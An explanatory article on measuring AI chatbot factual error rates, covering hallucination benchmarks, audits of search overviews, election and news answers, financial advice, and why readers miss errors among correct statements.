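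No model led in every subject. Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Among models whose size is public, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. A model that knows more is not necessarily more likely to decline the questions it can't answer.

### The position in December 2026

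Scores have risen a great deal since then, but they are not directly comparable. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped old questions that most models could answer, along with 600 that it had published, then added new ones and corrected faulty ones. GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers. Most models score lower on the new set, so comparing 39% in 2025 with today's figures probably understates the improvement.

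Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at its highest reasoning setting. The 12-point difference means that it gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. That is about 57% of the 21 questions it doesn't get right, and more than half even allowing for rounding in the published scores. About 87% of its definite answers are correct, compared with 44% for GPT-5 on the older, easier set.

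Google's models are far more cautious. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, which Google launched only to selected users, have hallucination rates of about 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) presents 4.2% as how often Carbon hallucinates on factual questions. That misreads the rate, because Carbon answers about 2% of all questions incorrectly.

Caution reduces the number of correct answers, and two published facts give the approximate size of the loss. Voss reports that Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly, so Carbon's accuracy is at least 45%. Its net score can't be higher than 64, because three settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top places with 67, 65 and 64. At Carbon's hallucination rate of 4.2%, a net score of 64 corresponds to an accuracy of about 65%. Carbon therefore falls between the last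 two rows here.

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, highest possible accuracy | 65 | 1 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, lowest possible accuracy | 45 | 2 | 53 |

Someone who switches from Fable 5.2 to Carbon avoids about ten wrong answers per 100 questions but loses at least 14 correct ones, possibly as many as 34. When Carbon does give a definite answer, it is correct at least 95% of the time. The switch is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct answer does good. The harm must be about 1.3 times the good if Carbon's accuracy is at the top of the range, and 3.5 times if it is at the bottom. Carbon seems clearly the better choice for checking a drug dose, while Fable 5.2 is better for a pub quiz.

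Some of the lost answers may reflect missing knowledge rather than caution. Separating the two would require running Carbon on the same questions with an instruction to guess, as Epoch does.

A model can also have a low hallucination rate without much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Small differences among the lowest rates also mean little. When Carbon came out, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) noted that it had a higher hallucination rate than Argon on a factual-knowledge test. Artificial Analysis now lists Carbon with the lowest rate and Argon with the second-lowest, but with Carbon at its medium reasoning setting and Argon at high.

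Grading on accuracy alone encourages models to guess, and these rankings may weaken that incentive. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's high place in the index partly to fewer hallucinations, so at least one prominent ranking now rewards developers whose models abstain.

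### Which facts models miss

Obscurity has the clearest link to error. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes an experiment in which Swiss and German researchers used 350 short questions. Some were about invented things, and others were about real but little-known ones, such as rarely cited papers and artworks in local galleries. The models tended to abstain on the invented things and give false answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a few fragments in the training text are enough to prompt an answer but too little to get it right. They didn't test that explanation directly, but it fits the theory that errors concentrate on facts seldom written down. The results also mean that abstaining on an invented name is poor evidence that a model will abstain on a real but obscure one.

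Numbers and dates are hard partly because they have to be exact. Accepting near misses on numbers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score on SimpleQA Verified by 1.9 points. Only about a fifth of the questions have numerical answers, so about one in ten of Gemini's numerical answers had been marked wrong for being slightly off. Such an answer is good enough for a reader who wants the approximate size of a crowd, but it may be an error for one copying the figure into a report. A date with the right month and year but the wrong day, however, is simply wrong. Haas and colleagues reduced dates from a third of the answers to about a fifth so that a weakness with dates would affect a model's score less.

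The evidence on less-used languages is indirect. AA-Omniscience is entirely in English, and many of its sources come from English-speaking countries. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) matched 1.7 billion statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts, to passages in 316 language editions of Wikipedia. Five languages supplied 63% of the matching passages, and the 200 smallest together supplied under 3%. A fact that English Wikipedia repeats on many pages may therefore appear only once in a small language's edition, or not at all. These counts are a reason to expect models to know less in smaller languages, but they don't measure what models know. *FactNet* cites earlier studies in which models' factual knowledge fell sharply outside English.

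These tests contain almost no recent facts. SimpleQA covers nothing after 2023, and fewer than 2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions concern something first published in 2025. A model that can't look anything up can't know about events after its training ended, so the tests mostly leave out questions that it is bound to get wrong or decline.

### How well models know what they know

When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, answers with higher percentages were right more often. But the models consistently overstated their confidence. The smaller models were less well calibrated, with o1-mini behind o1-preview and GPT-4o mini behind GPT-4o.

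Asking each question 100 times gave a better signal. Answers that came up more often were more often correct, and by this measure o1-preview was well calibrated. This suggests that, for some models, the consistency of repeated answers is a better guide to reliability than the model's stated confidence. However, the method requires many queries, and an ordinary user sees only one reply.

These models were from 2024. The newer abstention results are only a rough substitute for percentages, but they show large differences between developers in the same year. On a test that let models decline any question, Fable 5.2 was wrong on about 13% of the questions it answered, compared with 5% or less for Carbon.

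Better abstention may also leave the errors that are hardest to spot. Kim, Gal and colleagues (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, 2026) separate confident wrong answers from replies that openly express doubt. They used two models to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detection methods flagged the doubtful replies more often than the confident errors, even though readers can already see the doubt and need help spotting the confident errors.

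Kim and colleagues also asked the models each question in 30 different wordings, with varied instructions and settings. Some errors persisted in every version, while others disappeared in at least one, even though the new wording added no hints. Kim and colleagues compare the second kind to the way people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, despite knowing that it was Noah. For a typical question with this second kind of error, only about four or five of the 30 wordings produced the right answer. With so many attempts, some of those could be lucky guesses, especially where few answers are plausible. Still, a test that asks each question only once will count some facts as unknown that the model can produce.

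### Why these rates are not those of ordinary use

All three tests use questions chosen for being hard. SimpleQA excluded any question that four OpenAI replies all got right, Google removed more of the easy ones, and Artificial Analysis has removed easy questions twice. Selecting questions this way can greatly raise error rates. Suppose that four models each get a fixed 5% of everyday questions wrong, and that their errors are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the questions that at least one model missed, 18.5% of the questions remain, and each model's error rate rises from 5% to 27% even though the models haven't changed.

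Fable 5.2's 12 wrong answers per 100 are therefore a poor estimate of how often it misleads someone who asks about capital cities or film stars, though they may be a fair guide for a lawyer asking about minor Arkansas cases. The tests are better for comparing models on the same questions, but only if the models get the same instructions, as Epoch's abstention figures show.

Leaked answers are another risk for public tests, because a model's training data may include them. Epoch suspects this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified. Artificial Analysis reduces the risk by keeping most of its questions private. When it compared 86 models on the public and private parts of version 1.1 of its test, the average net scores differed by 0.2 points, so leaks had not noticeably inflated the results by then.

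Grading is a smaller source of uncertainty. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly and rankings stayed largely the same after it switched to better grading models in several of its tests in August 2026.

SimpleQA's format is also unlike ordinary use. Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that does well on one-line answers does equally well on long ones full of facts. Many products search the web before answering, and testers have since put SimpleQA questions to one of them, Google's AI Overviews.

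## Tests and audits of the products people use

At the request of the New York Times, a startup called Oumi ran SimpleQA's 4,326 questions through Google Search in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The Times reported that Google's AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October and 91% in February. Between the two tests, Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But the answers became harder to check, because the share of correct answers that were ungrounded rose from 37% to 56%.

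### What the 91% covers

Oumi's program took a screenshot of each overview and downloaded the passages it cited. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether the overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the cited passages supported each sentence in the overview. People checked a small sample of these judgements, including those for 25 accurate overviews.

An overview counted as correct if it got the requested fact right. One that gave the right year for Bob Marley's museum but the wrong street would have passed, so the 9% error rate leaves out many errors in other details.

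Google said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Errors in the answer key can explain only part of the 9% error rate, since OpenAI's own check of SimpleQA found faults in about 3% of the questions. Oumi says Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version differ by only about three percentage points.

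The complaint that the questions are unrealistic is stronger, but they may also have helped Google. Although SimpleQA's questions are hard to answer from memory, each has an answer that never changes and supporting pages on at least two websites, which helps a product that searches. Many everyday searches have neither of these advantages.

The Times article also estimates that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, a figure that is probably much too high. Applying the 9% error rate to Google's 5 trillion searches a year gives about 51 million wrong answers an hour, but not every search produces an overview, and most searches are probably easier than SimpleQA questions.

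### Correct answers that the links don't support

In February, 39% of Google's overviews were both correct and fully supported by their sources, down from about 54% in October, a share inferred from that month's figures. The answers became more accurate over that period, but readers could confirm a smaller share of them from the cited passages.

Oumi labels an overview ungrounded if any of its claims is unsupported, even if that claim is a side remark and the links confirm the answer. The cited passages supported 67% of individual claims. Longer overviews tend to make more claims and so have more chances to fail, which could explain some of the rise in ungrounded overviews, but Oumi gives no figures on length.

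HallOumi++ also checked claims against only the passages that Google's links pointed to. It could therefore count a claim as unsupported even if the same page supported it further down. Oumi calls unsupported claims hallucinations, but some of them are presumably true.

Source quality is a separate problem. Facebook was the second most cited source and Reddit the fourth. Correct overviews cited Facebook 5% of the time and incorrect ones 7%, so readers can infer very little from a Facebook link about whether the answer is right.

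### How much search helps

One part of Google's FACTS benchmark tests what models can answer from memory, and another tests what they can answer with web search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025), an AI-written summary of Google's paper, gives these accuracy scores.

| | From memory | With search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 7.4 |
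| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 21.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 42.6 |

The two parts use different questions, so the differences between their scores are only a rough measure of what search adds. Still, the gap between the best and worst of these models shrinks from 46 points from memory to 11 with search. Claude's low score from memory may partly reflect caution, since a related model, Claude 4 Sonnet, declined to answer 45% of the memory questions. Google built this benchmark, and its own model came first but still failed to answer about one in six of the search questions correctly.

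Searching the web also appears to make AI Overviews more accurate. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 without search was wrong 28% of the time, while the overviews in Oumi's analysis were wrong 9% of the time. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* suggests that Google was probably using a less capable "Flash" version of Gemini 3 in search. If so, the benefit of searching may be larger than these figures show.

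### Where searches go wrong

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit that traced chatbots' errors to their causes. On each of 14 days in February 2026, researchers generated 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's reporting by six regional BBC services, five of which publish in languages other than English. The questions covered details such as exact figures and named sources, and the researchers put each one to six chatbots. Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 (12%) were wrong. The best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right.

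Three language models then sorted the wrong answers by cause. In 39% of cases the chatbot had failed to find anything relevant enough, and in 33% it had answered from a related page that contained a different fact. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave the figure as 7%, but the chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%.

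When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always gave the right answer, so the Yo-Yo Ma error, where Google had the right page but misreported it, seems unusual. The Decoder describes another case in which Google found the right source, a tourism website, but named the wrong river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina.

The multiple-choice format made the test easier. When the Stanford researchers had chatbots write their own answers, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points, which would put even the best chatbot near 80%. But the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site, and three of the six chatbots almost never cited it. They had to find the BBC's details elsewhere, so the test may understate their accuracy on other news.

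Small mistakes in the question lowered accuracy far more. The researchers altered one detail in some of the US and Canadian questions, such as by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Four leading models had scored between 88% and 96% on the normal questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but answered 55% of the questions correctly, so a chatbot that points out a user's mistake may still give a wrong answer.

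Searching also exposes a chatbot to planted pages. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, wrote a blog post about a made-up hot-dog-eating championship and ranked himself first. A day later, Google's answer listed him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Google replied that most such examples involve searches people wouldn't really make.

### Election answers

Four organizations tested chatbots on questions about elections before the 2026 US midterms, and their error rates run from 0% to 90%.

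The most detailed account is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization. The researchers asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, once in English and once in Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. Fifteen questions per state were about voting rules, and five contained false or misleading claims. The models could search the web. For the questions about rules, the researchers compiled reference answers from official sources, a language model flagged possible faults, and seven analysts graded the replies by hand.

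In English, 71% of the answers about rules were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. Some errors were very simple. For example, Meta's model, Muse Spark, twice gave the election date as 4 November instead of 3 November.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and AI Overviews. The questions came word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the October answers about voting logistics contained outdated or inaccurate information. In 5.9%, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

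The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* covers only ChatGPT and Google AI. In late 2025, it found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's. In early 2026, it found no verifiable factual errors from either, though it judged many responses incomplete. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 news questions.

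| Source | What counted as a fault | Answers with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| States United Democracy Center, early 2026 | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Gardner, all election questions | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English | An outdated or inaccurate answer | 12% |
| Gardner, voting logistics only | An outdated or inaccurate stated fact | 13.9% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English | An outdated, inaccurate, incomplete or unclear answer | 29% |
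| Bloomberg Government, on Forum AI | At least one factual error | 36% |
| Bloomberg Government, on Forum AI | A failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

Much of the range in these figures comes from how a fault is defined. Forum AI's figure rises from 36% to 90% for the same answers when bias and sourcing count too. De la Fuente and colleagues say that 12% of answers could seriously mislead voters, but they leave out incomplete answers. By their own grading guide, an incomplete answer could lead to a missed deadline or a rejected ballot, so the share could be as high as 29%.

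Error rates also depend on which questions are asked. De la Fuente and colleagues chose to include states with recent rule changes and lawsuits, and they warn against treating their results as a national average. In Gardner's figures, chatbots erred far more often on questions about voting logistics than on the full set, which also covered topics such as candidates' backgrounds and policies.

Differences between models were large in both audits that report them. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of de la Fuente and colleagues' English questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered 150 of these questions once, so the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is eight answers and could easily be due to chance, but the gap between those two and the other four is too large to be.

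Utah asks voters to write four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but a ballot without them can still count if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule, 10 of 12 chatbot answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about mail voting, 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained that a matching signature was enough. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a chatbot may explain a rule correctly when asked about it directly and get it wrong when mentioning it in an answer to a broader question.

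### Questions in other languages

Every model that de la Fuente and colleagues tested did worse in Spanish. Only 55% of Spanish answers about voting rules were accurate and complete, 16 percentage points fewer than in English, and nearly two thirds of the drop came from incomplete answers. Gardner reports that on the same voting questions, 32% of the Spanish replies were refusals, error messages or blanks, compared with 14% in English.

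In the Stanford audit, average accuracy was 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other five services. The researchers blame the search rather than the models' command of Hindi, because English Wikipedia was the most cited source for the Hindi questions. A chatbot that searches mainly English pages can miss facts that are well documented in Hindi, and closed-book tests can't detect this problem.

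### Facts that have changed

SimpleQA excludes answers that change over time, so neither the closed-book scores nor Oumi's 91% covers outdated facts presented as current. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, encountered this error in late 2025 when he asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview said there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above a Daily Mail article about it.

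Such errors can cause harm when they concern voting rules. For 2026, Arizona gives voters whose signature doesn't match the one on file five calendar days after the election to fix the problem. Five of the six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested gave the old deadline of five business days, so a voter who trusted them could be two days late. For Pennsylvania, all six models said in at least one language that a missing or wrong date on the envelope could by itself invalidate a mail ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025.

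For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers and data scientists at the British charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. They graded the replies to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Some questions were simple and factual, while others concerned disputed subjects such as voter ID and asylum support.

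Full Fact called the results "mixed" overall. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some models presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, a model's answers were clearly inconsistent. Asking the same questions every day can catch answers that are right one day and wrong the next, which an audit that asks each question once will miss. However, 22 questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general.

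### Wrong answers and incomplete ones

For its study *Artificial Authority* (2026), Saturn, a British company that sells AI tools to financial advice firms, asked 18 models 121 questions on subjects such as pensions, tax and debt, putting each question to each model five times. The 17 models still in use failed 57% of the time on average. The study led to the September 2026 headline *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026).

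To pass, an answer had to include every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. This is a hard standard to meet. If an answer needs eight items and a chatbot gets each right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chatbot will pass only 43% of the time, which happens to be the average pass rate in Saturn's study.

Randall's breakdown of the failures suggests that about 32% of all answers failed mainly because they left something out, about 3.5% contained an invented rule, and a little over 1% relied on out-of-date regulations. The remaining failures, about a fifth of all answers, fall into categories that Randall doesn't list, which may well include wrong figures. The study is therefore good evidence that chatbots leave out important information, but it doesn't show that they state falsehoods most of the time. Saturn also has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose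 chatbots give poor financial advice.

In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered 100 questions about the news. They found significant problems in 51% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. Stokel-Walker's *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (2026) reports that only about a fifth of the answers contained factual mistakes such as wrong dates or numbers. The chatbots altered or made up about one in eight of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles.

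The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union then repeated the exercise with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that journalists graded more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages and found a significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing faults appeared in 31% of the answers, factual inaccuracies in 20% and missing context in 14%, and some answers had more than one of these problems. The 20% figure is the relevant one for how often the facts are wrong, because at least 25% of the answers had a significant problem but no significant factual inaccuracy.

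A bad source matters to readers who want to check an answer, but it is a different fault from a wrong date. The journalists also had a stake in the outcome, because broadcasters' reputations suffer when chatbots misquote them.

### Which version the auditors tested

Companies often object that auditors didn't test the product people use. In Gardner's results, Claude was wrong or outdated on one in three voting questions, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude's errors included giving voters in a Michigan district registration deadlines later than the real ones.

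McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, asked the companies to respond. Anthropic said that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

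The nonprofit's reply weakens Anthropic's objection but doesn't explain why Claude did so badly. One possible reason is that Claude didn't always search the web. De la Fuente and colleagues found that when models cited no sources, probably because they hadn't searched, only a third of their answers were complete. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* acknowledges that Claude doesn't automatically know about recent developments, and describes a test of whether more than 600 election prompts led it to search. The test doesn't measure whether Claude's answers are right.

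Google and OpenAI made similar complaints about another Full Fact project. Starting in February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked chatbots about false claims just before publishing articles on them, then asked again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. Google objected that the reporters had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and said that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims in its own check. But Google ran that check after Full Fact contacted it about the errors. By then Gemini could probably find Full Fact's articles, and some chatbots had already cited them in corrected answers.

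Full Fact doesn't say how many answers it checked, so the number 39 is not an error rate. Some entries on its list cover several models, and most entries are about whether a picture or video was genuine. A few are about simpler facts. For example, after Full Fact published an article about Zohran Mamdani, Grok corrected its original mistake but then wrongly said he was not the mayor of New York.

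Paid models also failed less often than free ones in Saturn's study (49% of the time versus 63%). The best of them, the paid Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the time, but Claude was the least accurate product on Gardner's voting questions. ChatGPT did well on elections but had the second-lowest score in a consumer test described in Which?'s *Can you trust AI?*, where some tools got the annual allowance for a British tax-free savings account wrong. A chatbot's rank in one audit is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it is on another subject, or even to how reliable a different version of it is.

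### Measurements on real conversations

Developers can avoid having to choose test questions by checking a chatbot's answers to questions people really ask. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT conversations with web browsing and found, as noted earlier, that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its answers contained a major incorrect claim. These figures are surprisingly close, because if every answer contained ten claims and errors fell at random, 37% of answers would contain at least one incorrect claim. Either most of the incorrect claims were minor, or they were concentrated in a small number of answers, or the typical answer made only a few claims. The per-claim figure is more relevant to a user who needs an exact date, because an error of one day might not count as major.

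These measurements include many conversations that aren't about single-answer questions, so they don't give the error rate for looking up a name or a number. Outsiders also can't check the measurements, because the conversations are private and OpenAI selects them, defines a major error and does the grading.

### Compared with what?

The Decoder points out that Oumi's analysis doesn't show whether people would have got better answers from ordinary search results. Websites contain errors too. The same objection applies to most of these audits, which compare a chatbot's answers with a reference answer, not with what a person would have found without a chatbot.

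SimpleQA offers a rough human baseline. In OpenAI's check of 1,000 questions, described earlier, the person answering made 13 real mistakes, or about one per 100. AI Overviews got nine per 100 wrong in Oumi's analysis. If about three of those nine came from faulty questions, AI Overviews made about six real mistakes per 100.

That comparison favours the person, because OpenAI kept only questions on which two other people agreed. The person was also working carefully for a test, and someone glancing at search results on a phone would probably make more mistakes. So the figures suggest that a careful search still beat AI Overviews in early 2026, but they don't show that a typical search did.

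In the audits of changing facts, an ordinary search would probably have worked better in some cases than in others. Punwasi could see the correct answer about Hulk Hogan just below the wrong one. A voter in Arizona who searched might have found the same old deadline that misled the chatbots, because election websites can still hold old pages and outdated PDFs, which de la Fuente and colleagues advise officials to look for.

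Answers to financial questions are even harder to judge. Randall reports no pass rate for human advisers, who would surely sometimes leave out a required figure or warning if they answered from memory. Many people who ask a chatbot about their pension wouldn't otherwise pay for advice, so for them the fair comparison is with a web search, a friend's opinion or a guess.

The missing baseline matters less for other conclusions. Showing that GPT-5.5 answered voting questions better than Muse Spark, or that models did worse in Spanish than in English, doesn't require testing humans. A wrong deadline is wrong however well other sources do. The baseline does matter for using these error rates to argue that people should stop asking chatbots, because the answer depends on what they would use instead. A voter who would otherwise have read an up-to-date county website is probably worse off asking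 a chatbot that gets one in three voting questions wrong, but one who would have relied on a vague memory of the last election may be better off.

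## Why errors among correct statements are hard to notice

Chatbot errors are easy to miss because they often appear among correct statements, and an error such as a wrong voting deadline can harm a voter who doesn't notice it. Even a low error rate per claim adds up over a long answer. If an answer makes 20 claims, each 98% likely to be true, and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. About one in three such answers therefore contains at least one error.

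| Reliability of each claim | Chance of an error in 5 claims | In 20 claims | In 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 98% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 99.5% | 2% | 10% | 22% |

The share of answers that contain an error depends on how errors cluster. At 98% reliability, a 20-claim answer contains 0.4 errors on average, however the errors are spread. But 2% of answers would contain an error if errors came only in batches of 20, compared with 40% if no answer had more than one.

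Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, checked whether false claims cluster together in biographies of 183 people written by GPT-4o. A false claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be false, with a correlation of about 0.1, but had no detectable effect on the claims after that. With a correlation that weak, the 33% in the example falls only to about 31%.

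That correlation compares each claim with the average for its own biography, so it leaves out differences between easy and hard subjects, which probably matter more. Suppose three quarters of a chatbot's answers are about well-known subjects, where 99.5% of claims are correct, and the rest are about obscure ones, where 93.5% are. The average is still 98%, and the share of 20-claim answers with an error drops to 26%, but that share is 10% for the well-known subjects and 74% for the obscure ones.

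Errors also become more common further into an answer. In GPT-4o's biographies, 97% of the claims in the opening sentence were accurate, compared with 92% in the second sentence and 91% across all sentences after the first. Accuracy was 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% in those of about 500 words. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the model running out of the facts it produces most reliably. The percentages are rough because the automatic checker that graded the claims agreed with people on only 89% of claims. Still, a reader who checks only the opening sentence has probably checked the most reliable part.

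### What a reader can check from memory

Most readers check an answer by comparing it with what they already know. For example, an answer might contain 15 familiar claims, each 99% likely to be correct, and 5 obscure ones, each 70% likely to be correct. The reader can judge only the familiar claims, and finds no fault with them 86% of the time (0.99¹⁵). This reassures the reader, who then trusts the other five, which contain 1.5 errors on average and at least one error 83% of the time.

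The facts a reader knows tend to be ones that many people know and write about, and models get obscure facts wrong more often. A reader who treats the familiar claims as a random sample will therefore underestimate the errors in the rest. In a random sample, 15 correct claims out of 15 would be decent evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, would give the next claim a 16 in 17 chance of being true, which implies 0.3 errors among the remaining five. The actual average is 1.5. The reader's original question is also likely to be about one of those five, since people seldom look up what they already know. Looking up just three of the five would reveal an error 66% of the time.

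Checking the familiar claims has some use. A chatbot that gets well-known facts wrong probably gets obscure ones wrong too, so finding an error is a good reason to doubt the rest, but finding none is a much weaker reason to trust it.

Even visible errors may not make people as wary as one might expect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults saw an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, then bid for a chance to use it. The average bid was $0.23 among people who saw it fail at simple diagrams and $0.25 among those who saw it fail at complicated ones. That difference is small enough to be chance, even though failures at simple diagrams might reasonably lower trust more.

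In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, Kubsch (2026) theorizes that readers automatically compare each claim with the beliefs it brings to mind. On this account, readers notice when a claim contradicts those beliefs. When a claim falls outside their knowledge and has no connection to those beliefs, the comparison gives no result, and confident wording may then lead them to accept it.

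Kubsch uses the example of why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. One wrong answer is that each bounce uses up some energy, which contradicts the familiar rule that energy is conserved. Another wrong answer is that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity dissipates energy as the ball rises. To reject that one, the reader has to recall that the ball regains that energy as it falls, which the technical wording may not bring to mind. Kubsch has not tested the theory on readers of chatbot answers.

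### The Moses illusion

Readers also overlook errors in facts they do know. In the best-known demonstration, people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked people four questions of this sort after warning them that some might be unanswerable. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that people gave answers such as "two" 52.3% of the time, even though they knew enough to spot the problem. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements to mark true or false, people still missed 26.5% of the errors. People were no longer fooled when Nixon replaced Moses, because they overlook a wrong name mainly when it is closely related to the right one.

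Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted by a wrong name or term, with "can't say" always among the options. The students answered 49% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong. Some of these errors came from ignorance, since a separate group from the same student population could supply the correct name or term only 70% of the time. In later experiments, they paid people for correct answers, which reduced these errors only slightly, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause.

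*Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) collects results from two decades of related experiments. Each row comes from a different set of experiments, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Lower miss rate | Higher miss rate |
|---|---|
| 9%: the sentence emphasized the wrong word | 34%: it emphasized another word |
| 18%: instructions stressed accuracy | 33%: instructions balanced accuracy and speed |
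| 31%: people had just studied the relevant facts | 35%: they had not |
| 20%: the false detail was in a main clause | 31%: it was in a subordinate clause |

The study in the last row is the closest to reading a chatbot's answer. Baker and Wagner (1987) gave people short explanatory paragraphs and asked them to underline false information. Even while looking for errors, people missed between a fifth and a third of them. Someone who only wants an answer would probably miss more. In the third row, studying the facts beforehand made little difference, but deeper knowledge does seem to help. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, found that people were less likely to miss errors within their own field.

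The illusion should apply well to side details that a reader could have corrected. A chatbot's wrong answers are often near misses, such as 1987 for 1986, and side details get little emphasis. If the reader in the earlier example overlooks half the errors in familiar claims, they will notice no error in the answer 93% of the time instead of 86%. However, the illusion can't explain why readers accept errors about things they never knew.

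Two experiments with AI output partly support this comparison. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI-generated scores for teaching videos, some of them deliberately wrong. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the score was off by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four. As with Moses and Noah, smaller differences were harder to spot, although scores, unlike dates, are a matter of judgement.

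In the older experiments, drawing attention to the wrong word helped people notice it, but a chatbot's clarifying question may make nearby errors harder to notice. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people reviewed chatbot responses with planted faults. When the chatbot had first asked a clarifying question, they reported 23% of the faults next to the point it had asked about and 37% of the faults elsewhere. The question may have reassured them that the chatbot had understood that point.

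### False facts learned from stories

An error that a reader misses can stay in memory. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories containing both true and false claims about the real world. On a general knowledge test soon afterwards, people were more likely to give an answer if they had read it in a story, whether it was right or wrong. Reading the stories more than once strengthened the effect.

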